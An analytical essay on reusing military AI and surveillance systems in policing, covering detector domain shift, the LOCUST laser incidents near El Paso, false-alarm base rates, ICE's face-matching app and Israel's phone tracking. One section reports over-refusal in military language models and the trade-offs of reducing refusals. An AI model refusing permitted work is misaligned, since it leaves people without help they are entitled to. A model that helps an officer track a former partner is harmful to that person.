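Researchers have measured the loss of accuracy by training a model in one setting and testing it in another. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. The network was right 96.8% of the time on held-out images from those scenes, but only 22.8% of the time on images from a factory area, a city and woodland. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

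Shaya then covered parts of the images to find out why. A network trained with the vehicles hidden still scored 75.6% in the familiar scenes, so much of the original score could be reached without seeing a vehicle. In the new scenes it scored 6.9%. Hiding the background instead raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%, which means the background had been misleading the network. But 30.8% is still poor, so the background explains only part of the loss.

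Accuracy also fell as the camera angle moved further from those in the training data, which is a warning for any city whose drones fly lower than the military's. With the amount of training data held constant, accuracy averaged 57% when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Adding images from the test angle for only some vehicle types made the network worse at recognizing the rest. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on vehicle types with no images from the test angle was 22.4% when no other type had such images, but only 9.0% when most other types did. In the second case, the network mistook most of the vehicles for types it had seen from that angle. A city that adds local pictures of cars but none of farm machinery could likewise make its system worse at recognizing farm machinery.

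Darkness produced the most extreme result. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors that search drone images for missing people. They fixed each detector's threshold on clear daylight images, as an agency would before a mission, and then simulated smoke, floods, rain and low light. Rain reduced detections by at most 11% on one of the two sets of images. At a light level equivalent to dim dusk, all three detectors found nobody on either set. On 300 real night images, they found 2 of 759 people. Training on darkened images helped somewhat in the simulation but not on real night images. Vinaykumar and Kamasani stress that the failure is silent, because the detector returns the same result for an empty frame as for one full of people it cannot find.

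Thermal cameras depend less on light, but detectors trained on their images can still fail when the footage changes. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, trained detectors to spot drones in several collections of thermal images and tested each detector on all of them. One missed 54% of drones in new footage from its own collection, and 3% of its alerts were wrong. On a collection filmed from another drone and stored in false colour, it missed 99.9%, and nearly 98% of its few alerts were wrong. Even within the first collection, it missed 12% of drones over water and 68% in urban areas. Police who buy counter-drone equipment for a stadium should therefore ask how much of the test footage came from cities.

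Older comparisons support this. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey, reports that one well-known detector performed 50% worse on drone images than on ground-level photographs, and another performed 30% worse. *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios* (2026) finds that in earlier studies, number-plate readers and vehicle recognition systems consistently performed worse when the training and test images came from different sources.

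All of these experiments used research models and public images, and none followed a fielded military product into a police force. They show how large the loss can be but can't predict it for a given purchase. A military product may have had far more varied training, but even that may not help if its developers tested it in too few places. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe. Repeatedly tuning it to that setting could make it worse elsewhere, including in places its training data covered. A buyer should ask where the developers tested the system as well as what they trained it on.

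### A language model adjusted for soldiers

Language models also depend on their setting, for example in what they refuse. Companies train public models to decline dangerous requests, and soldiers' ordinary questions about weapons or terrorist tactics often sound dangerous. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), the company EdgeRunner AI had US Army veterans write 221 realistic questions that a model might treat as unsafe. Among 31 public models, the worst refused 98.2% of the questions outright.

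The company's own military model at first answered only 3% of the veterans' questions. After the company altered it to refuse less, it answered 69.5% and lost an average of 2% on other military tasks. But it scored 13% lower than the original on a public test of common misconceptions about subjects such as health and law, a weakness that would matter to police. Another version answered 93% of the veterans' questions but lost 14% on military tasks.

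For a soldier in danger, the first trade may well be worth making. Now suppose that a company offers the model to a police department for drafting reports and answering officers' questions. At least three entries on the assumption list change:

- **Correct answers.** The company's military tests take their correct answers from official doctrine, while an officer needs state law and department policy. The failure would show as a fluent answer that cites the wrong rule on force.
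- **Cost of a refusal.** A refusal that delays a soldier may protect a resident, for example when an officer asks for help in tracking down a former partner. Officers may welcome the model's willingness as an improvement, so only a review of their requests would reveal the harm.
- **People affected.** FitzGerald and colleagues say that developers should keep such models away from vulnerable people, such as children, and should preserve safety behaviour that does not obstruct a mission. Police deal with children and people in crisis every day.

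The company measured refusals on military questions and on a general set of non-military prompts. Neither test measured how often the altered model would help an officer misuse police records, which a department would have to find out before giving anyone a login. A seller's usage terms might forbid that misuse, but the model could still help with it.

### When reuse is safe

Supporters of transfers can fairly ask why police software should be different from the other technology engineers routinely reuse. Satellite navigation began as a military system, and drivers don't need a list of its assumptions to use it. Rewriting everything for the police would be expensive. It might also be less safe, because new code brings new faults, while software that has been in service for years has usually had its worst faults fixed.

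Much of Selbst and colleagues' argument is right, but their claim that moving code to a new context will always disrupt the outcomes its designers intended is too strong for a navigation receiver. The receiver needs satellites, a clear view of the sky and a correct map, and a driver usually notices when it goes wrong. A threat detector relies on far more, including what people wear, what they carry and what officers do next.

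Some detectors work well on images from cameras they were not trained on. Lenhard and colleagues had footage of the same drone flights from two thermal cameras. A detector trained on the first camera's images scored 0.614 out of 1 on the second camera's, close to the 0.625 of a detector trained on the second camera's own images. In the other direction, the detector trained on the second camera's images scored 0.459 on the first camera's, compared with 0.690 for the one trained on the first. Some detectors trained on entirely different collections beat the locally trained one on a basic measure of detection. Training on outside data therefore doesn't in itself make a detector unsuitable, but nobody could have predicted these results from a sales brochure.

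Adapting a model to its new surroundings can also recover some of the loss. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) trained vehicle detectors on generated aerial images of the new location. These detectors scored 4% to 23% higher than ones trained only on the original location. Adaptation helps with differences in streets and vehicle types, but it does not address the entries on legal grounds, retention and contest.

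Reuse is safe when every assumption that matters still holds or someone has replaced it, and there is evidence for each from the new setting. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), which is about moving civilian technology into the military, goes through each capability separately and states what is already proven, what remains an untested transfer, and what engineers must add, test or harden. A police buyer can keep the same record for each assumption on the list. For the assumption about who is in view, the evidence is an error rate measured on local video. For the assumption about what "target" means, it is a written rule on what officers may do with an alert, and records showing that they follow it.

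Some entries will stay blank because the seller does not know the answer or the military will not release it. The Ariane board advised assuming that software is faulty until accepted methods show it to be correct, and a buyer should treat a blank the same way. Either the buyer tests the assumption behind the blank entry locally, or officers do not use the function that depends on it. Someone also has to review the list whenever the camera, the software version or the task changes. In one of Lenhard and colleagues' recordings, the camera apparently adjusted its own contrast, and a detector then lost a drone that was still in plain view.

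## Testing again for civilian conditions

In February 2026, border officers and then soldiers in Texas fired a military anti-drone laser before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civilian flying, had finished assessing its risk to other aircraft. By most accounts, the officers hit a party balloon and the soldiers hit a drone belonging to the border agency. Nobody has reported a fault in the laser on either occasion. The FAA and the military tested it together in March, and in August soldiers began using it against drones they linked to Mexican cartels.

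### How the laser finds and burns a drone

Reuters identified the weapon as a LOCUST, made by the American company AeroVironment. Trevithick (2026), in *This Is The LOCUST Laser That Reportedly Prompted Closing El Paso's Airspace*, describes a 20-kilowatt laser in a turret that fits on a light vehicle. An engagement has five steps:

1. A radar, or a receiver tuned to drones' radio signals, picks up an object and points the turret towards it.
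2. Video and infrared cameras in the turret find the object, and software keeps them on it as it moves.
3. The crew decides whether the object is a drone and whether it is a threat. The maker says its software helps with identification.
4. An operator presses the fire button, and automated checks allow or block the shot.
5. The beam stays on the drone until it has burned through something the drone needs to fly, such as its casing, wiring or a motor.

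The checks in step 4 are the main automated safeguard. According to AeroVironment's *Can a Laser Weapon Operate Safely in Civilian Airspace?* (2026), the laser fires only if it points away from protected zones, has locked on to a target and finds no fault in its own parts. A command system that combines radar with signals from aircraft can also block the shot. None of the checks the company lists concerns what the target is, so a laser locked on to a balloon in an empty sky could pass them all. Avoiding a wrong target therefore depends mostly on the crew's judgement in step 3.

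A beam can also do harm beyond its target. Iain Boyd, an engineer quoted in Scientific American's *How antidrone lasers work—and why flights stopped over El Paso*, warns that a beam that misses travels a long way and might dazzle a pilot, and that shiny materials scatter it. AeroVironment replies that the beam spreads out past its focus and loses about nine-tenths of its intensity within a few hundred metres. A beam too weak to burn metal can still dazzle, so both claims can be true. American pilots reported 12,840 laser strikes in 2024, mostly from handheld pointers.

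### The balloon and the border agency's drone

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth approved the loan of the laser to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), according to a source in DefenseScoop's *Customs and Border Protection personnel — not U.S. troops — used military laser* (2026). Soldiers from the military's border task force trained CBP's staff to use it. CBP had the legal authority to shoot down drones in that area, which the soldiers lacked.

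The FAA was still assessing the laser's safety. *Airspace Closure Over Laser Weapon Use A Glaring Example* (Altman, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the FAA had warned the Pentagon it would have to close the nearby airspace if it didn't get enough time and information. The FAA and the Pentagon planned to meet on 20 February, but before then CBP fired the laser near Fort Bliss, an Army base beside El Paso's airport.

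At 11:30 p.m. on 10 February, the FAA closed the airspace over El Paso for a planned ten days, but reopened it the next morning. The full closure would have lasted until the day after the planned meeting, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Kim, Finley and colleagues (2026) report in *Pete Hegseth's plan to test anti-cartel lasers* that airlines cancelled 14 flights. Medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away. El Paso's mayor said he heard of the closure only after the FAA had ordered it.

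Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the FAA and the military had acted against a cartel drone incursion and neutralised the threat. Another administration official said several cartel drones had entered US airspace and that the Defense Department had disabled them.

Unnamed officials gave reporters a different account. One said that CBP had fired at what it suspected was a cartel drone but now appeared to be a Mylar party balloon, according to WXPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026). Other news organisations heard the same from their own sources, though one official told CBS News that the military had also disabled at least one real cartel drone that week. According to an Associated Press story carried by Michigan Public (2026), the laser hit nothing.

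The balloon account has more support, although it rests on anonymous sources. The Army has since weakened the government's version by describing the shots of August 2026 as the laser's first use to defeat cartel-linked drones on the southern border (Lopez, 2026, *Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future*). If so, the military used something other than the laser, such as a jammer, on any cartel drone it stopped in February.

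On 25 February, soldiers used the laser to shoot down a small CBP drone near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. In a joint statement, the Pentagon, CBP and the FAA said the drone had been "seemingly threatening" and inside military airspace, far from homes and airliners (Altman and Newdick, 2026, *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small*). CBP had not told the task force about the flight, and a preliminary internal report described in FLYING's *Pentagon Anti-Drone Laser Prompts 2nd Texas Airspace Closure* gives this as the reason soldiers treated the drone as unknown. On 26 February the FAA extended flight restrictions around Fort Hancock until 24 June.

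### Three assumptions that failed in Texas

The military had already deployed the system overseas, according to two sources in CBS News' *Why is the U.S. government exploring using high-energy lasers*. A list of assumptions for overseas use would have included three that were wrong in Texas.

A commander in a war zone can often keep civilian aircraft away from a weapon, but Fort Bliss is next to a commercial airport. The military knew about this problem. In October 2024, Jason Mayes, a test official at US Northern Command, said his biggest worry about lasers was what the beam would do beyond its target, and he mentioned passing aircraft, satellites and hikers on a hill.

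Another assumption is that an unknown object is probably hostile. This is sensible at a base in the Gulf during an Iranian drone attack. In the United States, where people have registered more than 1.7 million drones, the object could be a balloon, or a drone belonging to a farmer, a photographer or the police.

The last is that friendly forces know about each other's flights. Military units normally learn of them from shared orders and a common picture of the airspace. At Fort Hancock, the soldiers were there to support CBP, and their task force had trained CBP's staff on the same laser a few weeks earlier, yet neither had a reliable way to learn what the other was flying.

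### What the FAA examined

The FAA, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force and about six other agencies tested the laser on 7 and 8 March at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. DefenseScoop's *Inside a 'first of its kind' counter-drone laser test* (2026) gives the fullest account. Testers fired the laser at a Boeing 767 fuselage on the ground. According to a task force spokesperson, up to eight seconds of fire at the laser's maximum effective range caused no structural damage. On the second day, aircraft flew behind simulated targets to check that the laser shut off when it received the signal airliners broadcast to report their position.

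While the laser was tracking a simulated threat without firing, it unexpectedly shut down. The testers worked out that it had detected an aircraft approaching Albuquerque, far beyond the beam's reach but almost directly behind the target. Colonel Scott McLellan, the task force's deputy director, called this a "tipping point" in showing the FAA that the safeguard worked. The testers also collected data on eye safety for aircrews, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *JIATF-401, FAA Complete Counter-Drone Laser Tests at White Sands*.

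These results are encouraging but narrow. McLellan said that the testers fired from various distances, but the military published a result only for the maximum effective range, where the beam is weaker than it is close up. An undamaged fuselage is also little evidence that the beam is safe for a pilot's eyes. The shut-off depends partly on a signal that some light aircraft are not legally required to send, though the command system's radar should help to find them.

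The published results also leave out target misidentification, a mistake crews made twice in February. A party balloon broadcasts no position, so a safeguard triggered by aircraft signals would not protect it. McLellan said that the tests included unknown aircraft and that the system blocked shots in several scenarios. Neither agency has published how often a crew mistook a harmless object for a hostile drone.

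On 10 April the FAA (2026) and the Pentagon announced a safety agreement and said that counter-drone lasers "do not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft". The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said that they do not increase the risk to the flying public. These are different standards, since "undue" leaves room for some added risk. The task force declined to release the agreement, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell which standard the assessment applied.

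*Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarizes the main terms. The military may use the laser under conditions agreed in advance, the agencies share information about what is flying, and the FAA keeps oversight of every deployment. Sharing information should prevent another incident like the one at Fort Hancock, as long as CBP reports its own flights too.

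### Eleven drones and a 75% fall

Soldiers shot down three drones in the Rio Grande Valley on 25 and 26 August. The task force said it judged them hostile because they were directly supporting activities that physically threatened troops and border officers. That is a stricter test than not knowing whose the drones were. Ryan (2026), in *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%*, reports that a total of 11 drones were destroyed in ten days. The 75% fall in drone activity comes from military officials quoted in Watson (2026), *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*, and covers only that valley and less than two weeks.

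The military has not published how many drones it saw before or after. The brigade's commander declined to give daily counts, according to MiGFlug's *AMP-HEL* (2026), a post on a military aviation blog. Officials concede that smugglers may have moved their flights elsewhere. Counts from neighbouring stretches of the border could show whether they did.

Shooting down eleven drones in ten days is about one a day. Along the whole border, the government detected more than 27,000 drones in the second half of 2024, or nearly 150 a day. Unless a handful of drones made most of the flights in the valley, shooting down one a day cannot by itself have cut flights there by three-quarters. The rest of any real drop would have to come from smugglers who stopped flying or flew around the area, or from normal variation over a short period.

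Neither figure measures safety or correct identification. The count of 11 does not show how many times a crew nearly fired at something harmless. The military also did not say whether the first three drones were over American or Mexican territory (Stone, 2026, *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border*).

Laser Wars, a newsletter on laser weapons, points out that the August shots apparently caused no airspace closure, which is better evidence for the retest. Officials also told CBS News that they now coordinate regularly with the FAA. The FAA's intervention therefore changed how the military used the laser. The arrangement has not yet been through a change of government, and outsiders cannot check whether crews follow the agreement while it stays secret.

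### Why the test came only after two incidents

The agencies had time to test sooner. Northern Command had identified the hazards 16 months before the first shot, and once the agencies wanted a test, they held one within ten days of the second incident.

The FAA's weak position explains more. The law requires the Pentagon to coordinate with the FAA before any counter-drone action that could affect aviation safety, but the FAA could not physically stop CBP from firing. It could close the airspace, but doing so harmed passengers and hospitals first. Responsibility was also split, because the Army owned the laser, CBP fired it and the FAA was responsible for the safety of nearby aircraft.

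The two incidents made it politically difficult to continue without a test. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that senators from both parties criticised the agencies' coordination after a closed briefing on 4 March. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote that using the laser without adequate FAA coordination "likely violated the law", according to Reuters. Senator Tammy Duckworth asked the inspectors general of three departments to investigate.

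The Pentagon had a reasonable case for hurrying. Smugglers fly drones across the border almost every day, partly to watch border officers, and a regulator with no deadline can hold up a useful tool indefinitely. But the planned meeting was days away. A rule that bars the Pentagon from firing until the regulator decides, and sets a deadline for that decision, would address its complaint.

### A retest for other transfers

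A council or agency can take four steps from the laser case:

1. Appoint a safety authority that neither buys nor sells the system, and give it the power to refuse. The FAA can do this for anything that affects aircraft. Face matchers and threat detectors have no such regulator, so a council would have to choose a body, such as a university laboratory, and make the purchase depend on its findings.
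2. Test for harm to civilians as well as for success against targets. For a counter-drone system, the test should include balloons, birds, hobby drones and the drones of neighbouring agencies, and the testers should publish how often the crew chose wrongly.
3. Write down the conditions under which the approval holds, including places, weather, staff training and the exact model. MiGFlug reports that in September the Army ordered a 30-kilowatt version of LOCUST. Results from the 20-kilowatt laser do not show that a stronger beam is safe.
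4. Give notice before use. The operator should tell air traffic control, the city, hospitals and every agency that flies nearby, and those agencies should report their own flights in return.

The fourth step costs the least, and it would probably have been enough at Fort Hancock, where a phone call from CBP could have saved its drone.

### Which police may now stop drones

Until December 2025, only a few federal agencies could lawfully disable a drone. The SAFER SKIES Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December as part of the annual defence act, extended the power to state, local, tribal and territorial police and to prison agencies. According to *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority*, a summary by the law firm Woods Rogers, they may detect, track, seize, disable or destroy a drone that poses a credible threat to people, major events, critical infrastructure or prisons.

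The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that agencies using this power must meet training and certification requirements, which the Justice and Homeland Security departments set out in an interim rule in July 2026. The rule also covers which technologies police may use, according to the FCC, the federal regulator of radio communications. A police chief who is offered a military laser or jammer should first check whether the rule allows it.

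A good argument for the change is that local officers guard most stadiums and prisons and usually arrive before any federal team. But it also increases the number of agencies that might fire at each other's drones. Days after the El Paso closure, Funk (2026) wrote in *Congress let more law enforcement agencies to down rogue drones* that giving more agencies this power could make similar situations more likely. An officer can also be trained and certified without anyone having tested the equipment among the aircraft, phones and radios of that officer's city.

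Part of the new framework is also in dispute. The day after the departments released their rule, the FCC issued its own measures on counter-drone equipment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) reports that CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, has asked the FCC to reconsider, arguing that the agency's ruling conflicts with its earlier interpretation of jamming. A force that plans to buy a jammer should check whether that ruling still stands.

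## Recalculating false alarms for a civilian population

Suppose a counter-drone crew mistakes one in every hundred harmless objects for a hostile drone. At a base under attack, where much of what flies nearby is hostile, most of its alerts will be right. If the same crew works equally well over a city, nearly all of its alerts will be wrong, because almost nothing there is hostile. Anyone who buys a detector with a good military record therefore has to recalculate what share of its alerts will be false in the place where police will use it.

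### Why a good detector is usually wrong about rare targets

The calculation needs three numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of everything else that it flags by mistake. The base rate is the share of the people or objects examined that really are targets. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, combines them to give the probability that an alert is right:

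P(target | alert) = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here, s is the sensitivity, f is the false-alarm rate, and b is the base rate. The numerator is the share of checks that produce a true alert, and the denominator is the share that produce any alert.

Take an invented detector that catches 99% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In a million checks, it gives these results:

| Base rate | Real targets | True alerts | False alarms | Chance that an alert is right |
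|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | About 10 | About 10,000 | About 0.1% |

The higher base rate might fit a road that insurgents use, and the lower one a city street. In both places, an alert multiplies the odds that the person flagged is a target by 99, the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. Odds of 1 to 99 on the road become even, while odds of 1 to 99,999 on the street become about 1 to 1,010.

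To restore even odds that an alert on the street is correct, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate about a thousandfold, from 1% to about 0.001%. Better sensitivity would barely help, because catching every target would add only one true alert in ten million checks.

A seller's claim of "99% accuracy" doesn't show how many targets a detector misses or how many false alarms it raises. If one in 100,000 people on the street is a target, a detector that never raises an alert is 99.999% accurate. A buyer should ask for the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate separately, measured on local people and images.

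Police can respond to a low base rate in two ways. They can check fewer people, for example only those who match a witness's description, so that a larger share of those they check are real targets. They can also require further evidence. If a second detector is as good as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, an alert from both is right about 9% of the time on the street, and an alert from three such detectors is right about 91% of the time. A colleague who looks at the same blurred picture adds much less, because they will often make the same mistake as the software.

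### When an alert is worth acting on

Whether to act also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an alert is right, C_fa the cost of acting on a false alarm and C_miss the cost of ignoring a real target. Acting on the alert has an average cost of (1 − p) × C_fa, and ignoring it has an average cost of p × C_miss. Acting is therefore worthwhile when:

p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

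If soldiers guarding a base judge a miss to be nine times as harmful as a false alarm, they should act on an alert whenever the probability that it is correct is above 0.1. If a false alarm is nine times as harmful as a miss, as it may be when armed officers would enter a home, police should act only when that probability is above 0.9. The hypothetical detector's alerts on the insurgents' road are correct half the time, so the soldiers should act on them and the police should not. Acting on an alert from the city street is justified only if a miss is at least about 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm.

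The threshold depends on the action as well as the agency. A weak alert can justify looking at the video again, because that takes very little effort. A search or an arrest needs much stronger evidence, and the law sets a minimum for both, regardless of how the agency weighs false alarms against missed detections.

Setting any alert threshold involves weighing a frightened family against a missed attacker, even if, as critics fairly object, the two can't be put on the same scale. A police chief may be blamed for a missed attacker but doesn't suffer the consequences of a false match, such as a night in a cell. Someone outside the force should therefore help decide how to weigh the two errors.

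### From military checkpoints to immigration stops

In Iraq and Afghanistan, American troops used portable kits at checkpoints, on raids and at base gates to record people's faces, irises and fingerprints and compare them with military watchlists. Specialists also lifted fingerprints from bomb parts, so a match could link someone to a particular attack. A wrong match could put an innocent person in detention.

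American immigration officers now identify people in the field with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. The app uses a method similar to that of the military kits, but its face matching relies on a civilian system normally used to check people entering or leaving the United States, according to 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*. The military's experience with its kits is therefore not evidence of the app's accuracy.

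An officer photographs a person's face with a phone. The app sends the photograph to the Traveler Verification Service, run by the border agency CBP, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, which draws on a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) privacy analysis. If the face produces no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints, which the app compares with another database. After a match, the officer sees the person's name, date of birth and nationality, and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation, according to 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*.

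The procedure calls for fingerprints only when the face search finds nobody. An officer who gets a wrong name from the face search is therefore not prompted to check fingerprints, which could correct the error.

Searching a larger database also produces more false matches. At an airport gate, software can compare a traveller with photographs of only the people booked on one flight, whereas Mobile Fortify searches 200 million images. Suppose a face matcher confuses two different people once in a million comparisons. Searching 1,000 images would produce a false match about once in a thousand searches, while searching 200 million would produce about 200 false matches every time. Engineers can set a stricter threshold and show only the best match, but a stricter threshold misses more of the right people, and the best match may still be the wrong person.

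The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, runs the main public accuracy tests of face-matching algorithms. In 2019 it tested 189 algorithms and found that many produced false matches in one-to-one comparisons 10 to 100 times more often for some demographic groups than for others. The best algorithms had much smaller gaps. The false-alarm rate in some neighbourhoods can therefore be far higher than the citywide rate. The tests also relied largely on photographs such as visa pictures and mugshots, which are usually better than a picture of someone turned away from the camera on a dark street.

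Wired's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are* reports, based on government records, that Mobile Fortify is not designed to identify people reliably in the street. It also reports that DHS launched the app in spring 2025 without the scrutiny such technology had normally received.

The best-documented error happened in Oregon in October 2025. Officers scanned a woman they had detained during an immigration raid, and the facial recognition app returned two different names, both wrong. The account comes from a CBP official's testimony, which 404 Media obtained and reported in *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. The immigration agency ICE has told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate.

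Calling a match "definitive" is hard to defend because the word implies a probability of one, which no matcher with a false-alarm rate above zero can provide. A birth certificate is also evidence, and an officer should consider a match less likely to be correct when the certificate contradicts it. The error in Oregon came to light because two scans of the same woman's face returned different names. If officers had scanned her only once, they would have had one wrong name and less reason to doubt it.

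A scan can also help the person stopped. In Chicago, agents detained a man named Gutiérrez who was not carrying identification, according to IBTimes UK's *ICE Facial Recognition Tech*. He told them he had papers, and they accepted this after photographing his face. The app's result was correct, but it came after the agents had detained him.

Neither story gives an error rate. ICE has used the app more than 100,000 times, according to one estimate cited by Wired. If one scan in 1,000 gave a wrong name, about 100 people would have been affected; at one in 50, it would be about 2,000. Journalists cannot work out the true rate from individual cases, but ICE could estimate it by checking a random sample of matches against fingerprints, and publish the result.

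Officers have also used the app far from the border. In *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) describe its use in an operation across Minnesota that led to an estimated 4,000 arrests. They argue that it turned immigration enforcement into a dragnet that could reach citizens as well as immigrants. Testing that argument requires the number of people officers scanned and released, which the arrest count does not include.

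*ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) describes an internal DHS document that lays out a plan to give a related app to potentially more than a thousand local police agencies. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reports that some local police already had access to an ICE face-matching app by June 2026. Nate Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union told Cox that the system is known to generate false matches and keeps people's data for 15 years. Just Futures Law (2026), an advocacy group, notes that ICE does not let people decline a scan.

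Wider use probably lowers the base rate, because immigration officers often have some reason to look for a particular person, while a local officer might scan anyone at a traffic stop. An earlier version for local police also gave officers less to check. According to Just Futures Law, it reportedly showed no detailed information about the person and directed the officer either to release them or to contact ICE. Without seeing a name, an officer cannot notice when two scans of the same person return different names.

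A police chief offered such an app should ask ICE how many scans it has made, how many produced a match, and how many matches later proved wrong. Without these figures, officers should treat a match as a reason to check fingerprints or documents, not as grounds to detain anyone.

### Israel's phone tracking for COVID-19

Israel has published far more about errors in its use of a counterterrorism system on the general public. In March 2020 its domestic security service, the Shin Bet, began using phone tracking to trace people who had been near COVID-19 patients. Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021) classes this tracking as military surveillance technology, although the Shin Bet is not part of the army. Much as in a transfer to the police, a method meant for a small number of suspects now affected everyone with a phone.

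Israelis call the system "the Tool". It is a database that has taken in records of all the country's phone and internet communications, though not their content, for nearly two decades, according to Cahane (2021), in *The Collapsed Bridge Loan*. The tracing worked in four steps:

1. The Health Ministry sent the Shin Bet the details of a person who had tested positive.
2. The Shin Bet retraced that person's movements over the previous 14 days.
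3. It searched for phones that had been within two metres of the patient's for at least 15 minutes.
4. The ministry sent the owners of those phones a text message ordering them to quarantine.

The location data was not precise enough for the third step. Knowing which building a wanted man is in may be enough to find him, but to decide who must quarantine, officials had to know who had been within two metres of a patient. The Tool sometimes flagged people in other flats or on other floors.

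After a month, Israeli authorities reported that the system had identified 36.8% of known cases with a false-positive rate of 5%, according to *Best Practice Guidance for Digital Contact Tracing Apps*. Later figures were much worse.

The most careful early figures come from a government audit, the State Comptroller of Israel's *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*. By 3 August 2020 the Shin Bet had located 499,577 contacts, of whom 17,719, or 3.5%, were infected. By comparison, about 24% of the contacts that investigators found by interviewing patients were infected. The 17,719 cases equalled 28.5% of all the patients whose details the Health Ministry had sent to the Shin Bet.

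Under the cost formula, ordering a contact with a 3.5% chance of infection into quarantine is worthwhile only if missing an infected person does at least 28 times as much harm as confining a healthy one. At a 24% chance, the ratio is about three. During a pandemic, when one person could infect many others, a government could reasonably defend either ratio, but the higher one requires the state to be far surer of how much harm quarantine prevents.

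The real gap between the two methods was probably smaller. Interviews identify many relatives who live with the patient and are more likely to catch the virus. After the Health Ministry removed family members and duplicates, it put the Shin Bet's rate at 7.3%. The count also included only infections found by testing, and *Evaluating the Efficiency of Contact Tracing Technologies* (Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz, 2020) reports that only 20.7% of people who received a quarantine message had been tested.

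*Israel's virus surveillance tool tests its democratic norms* (Israel Hayom, 2021) gives ministry figures for July 2020 to early January 2021. Phone tracking sent 950,000 people into quarantine, of whom 46,000, or about 5%, were infected. Ordinary tracing sent about 900,000, of whom 63,000, or 7%, were infected. Shwartz Altshuler disputes these figures and believes that phone tracking found far fewer infected people than ordinary tracing did.

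### Wrongful quarantines and appeals

A healthy person who really did sit beside a patient was not a false alarm in the Shin Bet's search, which looked for close contacts. A person who was never near one was. Estimates of how many such people Israel quarantined vary enormously:

| Source of the estimate | People wrongly quarantined |
|---|---|
| A Health Ministry representative speaking to parliament | More than 12,000 |
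| Shwartz Altshuler, from official data | At least 100,000 |
| Justice Isaac Amit of the Supreme Court | Almost 400,000 |

The lowest figure, in The Jerusalem Post's *12,000 Israelis mistakenly quarantined by Shin Bet's tracking system*, is clearly too low for the whole programme, because Ynet reported that 50,000 people had left quarantine after appealing. Amit's figure, reported in All Israel News' *Abuse of power?*, is close to 40% of the ministry's 950,000 quarantines. That percentage, also from the court case, is roughly the share of messages that proved unjustified on examination. Applying it to all quarantines gives too high a total if officials mainly examined messages that people had challenged, because someone who spent the day at home alone is more likely to appeal than someone who rode a crowded bus. Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz used accepted appeals from early July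 2020 to estimate a false-positive rate of 17% to 24%, which may be too low because many people with a good case probably never appealed.

Even by cautious estimates, the failure was serious. One man ordered into quarantine lived in London and could not have met a patient in Israel, according to Israel Hayom's *Israelis sue government for forcing them into quarantine* (2020). More than 30,000 people received messages in a single weekend, and the ministry apologised to those it had wrongly ordered into quarantine.

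Appeals corrected many mistakes. The State Comptroller of Israel reported that between 1 July and 26 August 2020, the ministry's call centres accepted about 62% of objections to quarantine, rejected about 13%, and closed the rest for other reasons. But people had to stay in isolation until they had an answer, and the ministry's hotlines were overwhelmed. Amit calculated that if each of the 400,000 had needed three days to get released, the economy would have lost 1.2 million workdays.

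The comptroller told the Shin Bet to study the appeals for faults in its location tools. Any police force with a new detector can do the same from the first day, as long as it tells people when the detector has flagged them. The comptroller also asked the ministry to reconsider its messages' wording to reflect the location findings more precisely. If the ministry had asked people to get tested, a wrongly flagged person would have lost an hour or two instead of up to two weeks, and under the cost formula a much weaker alert could justify that request.

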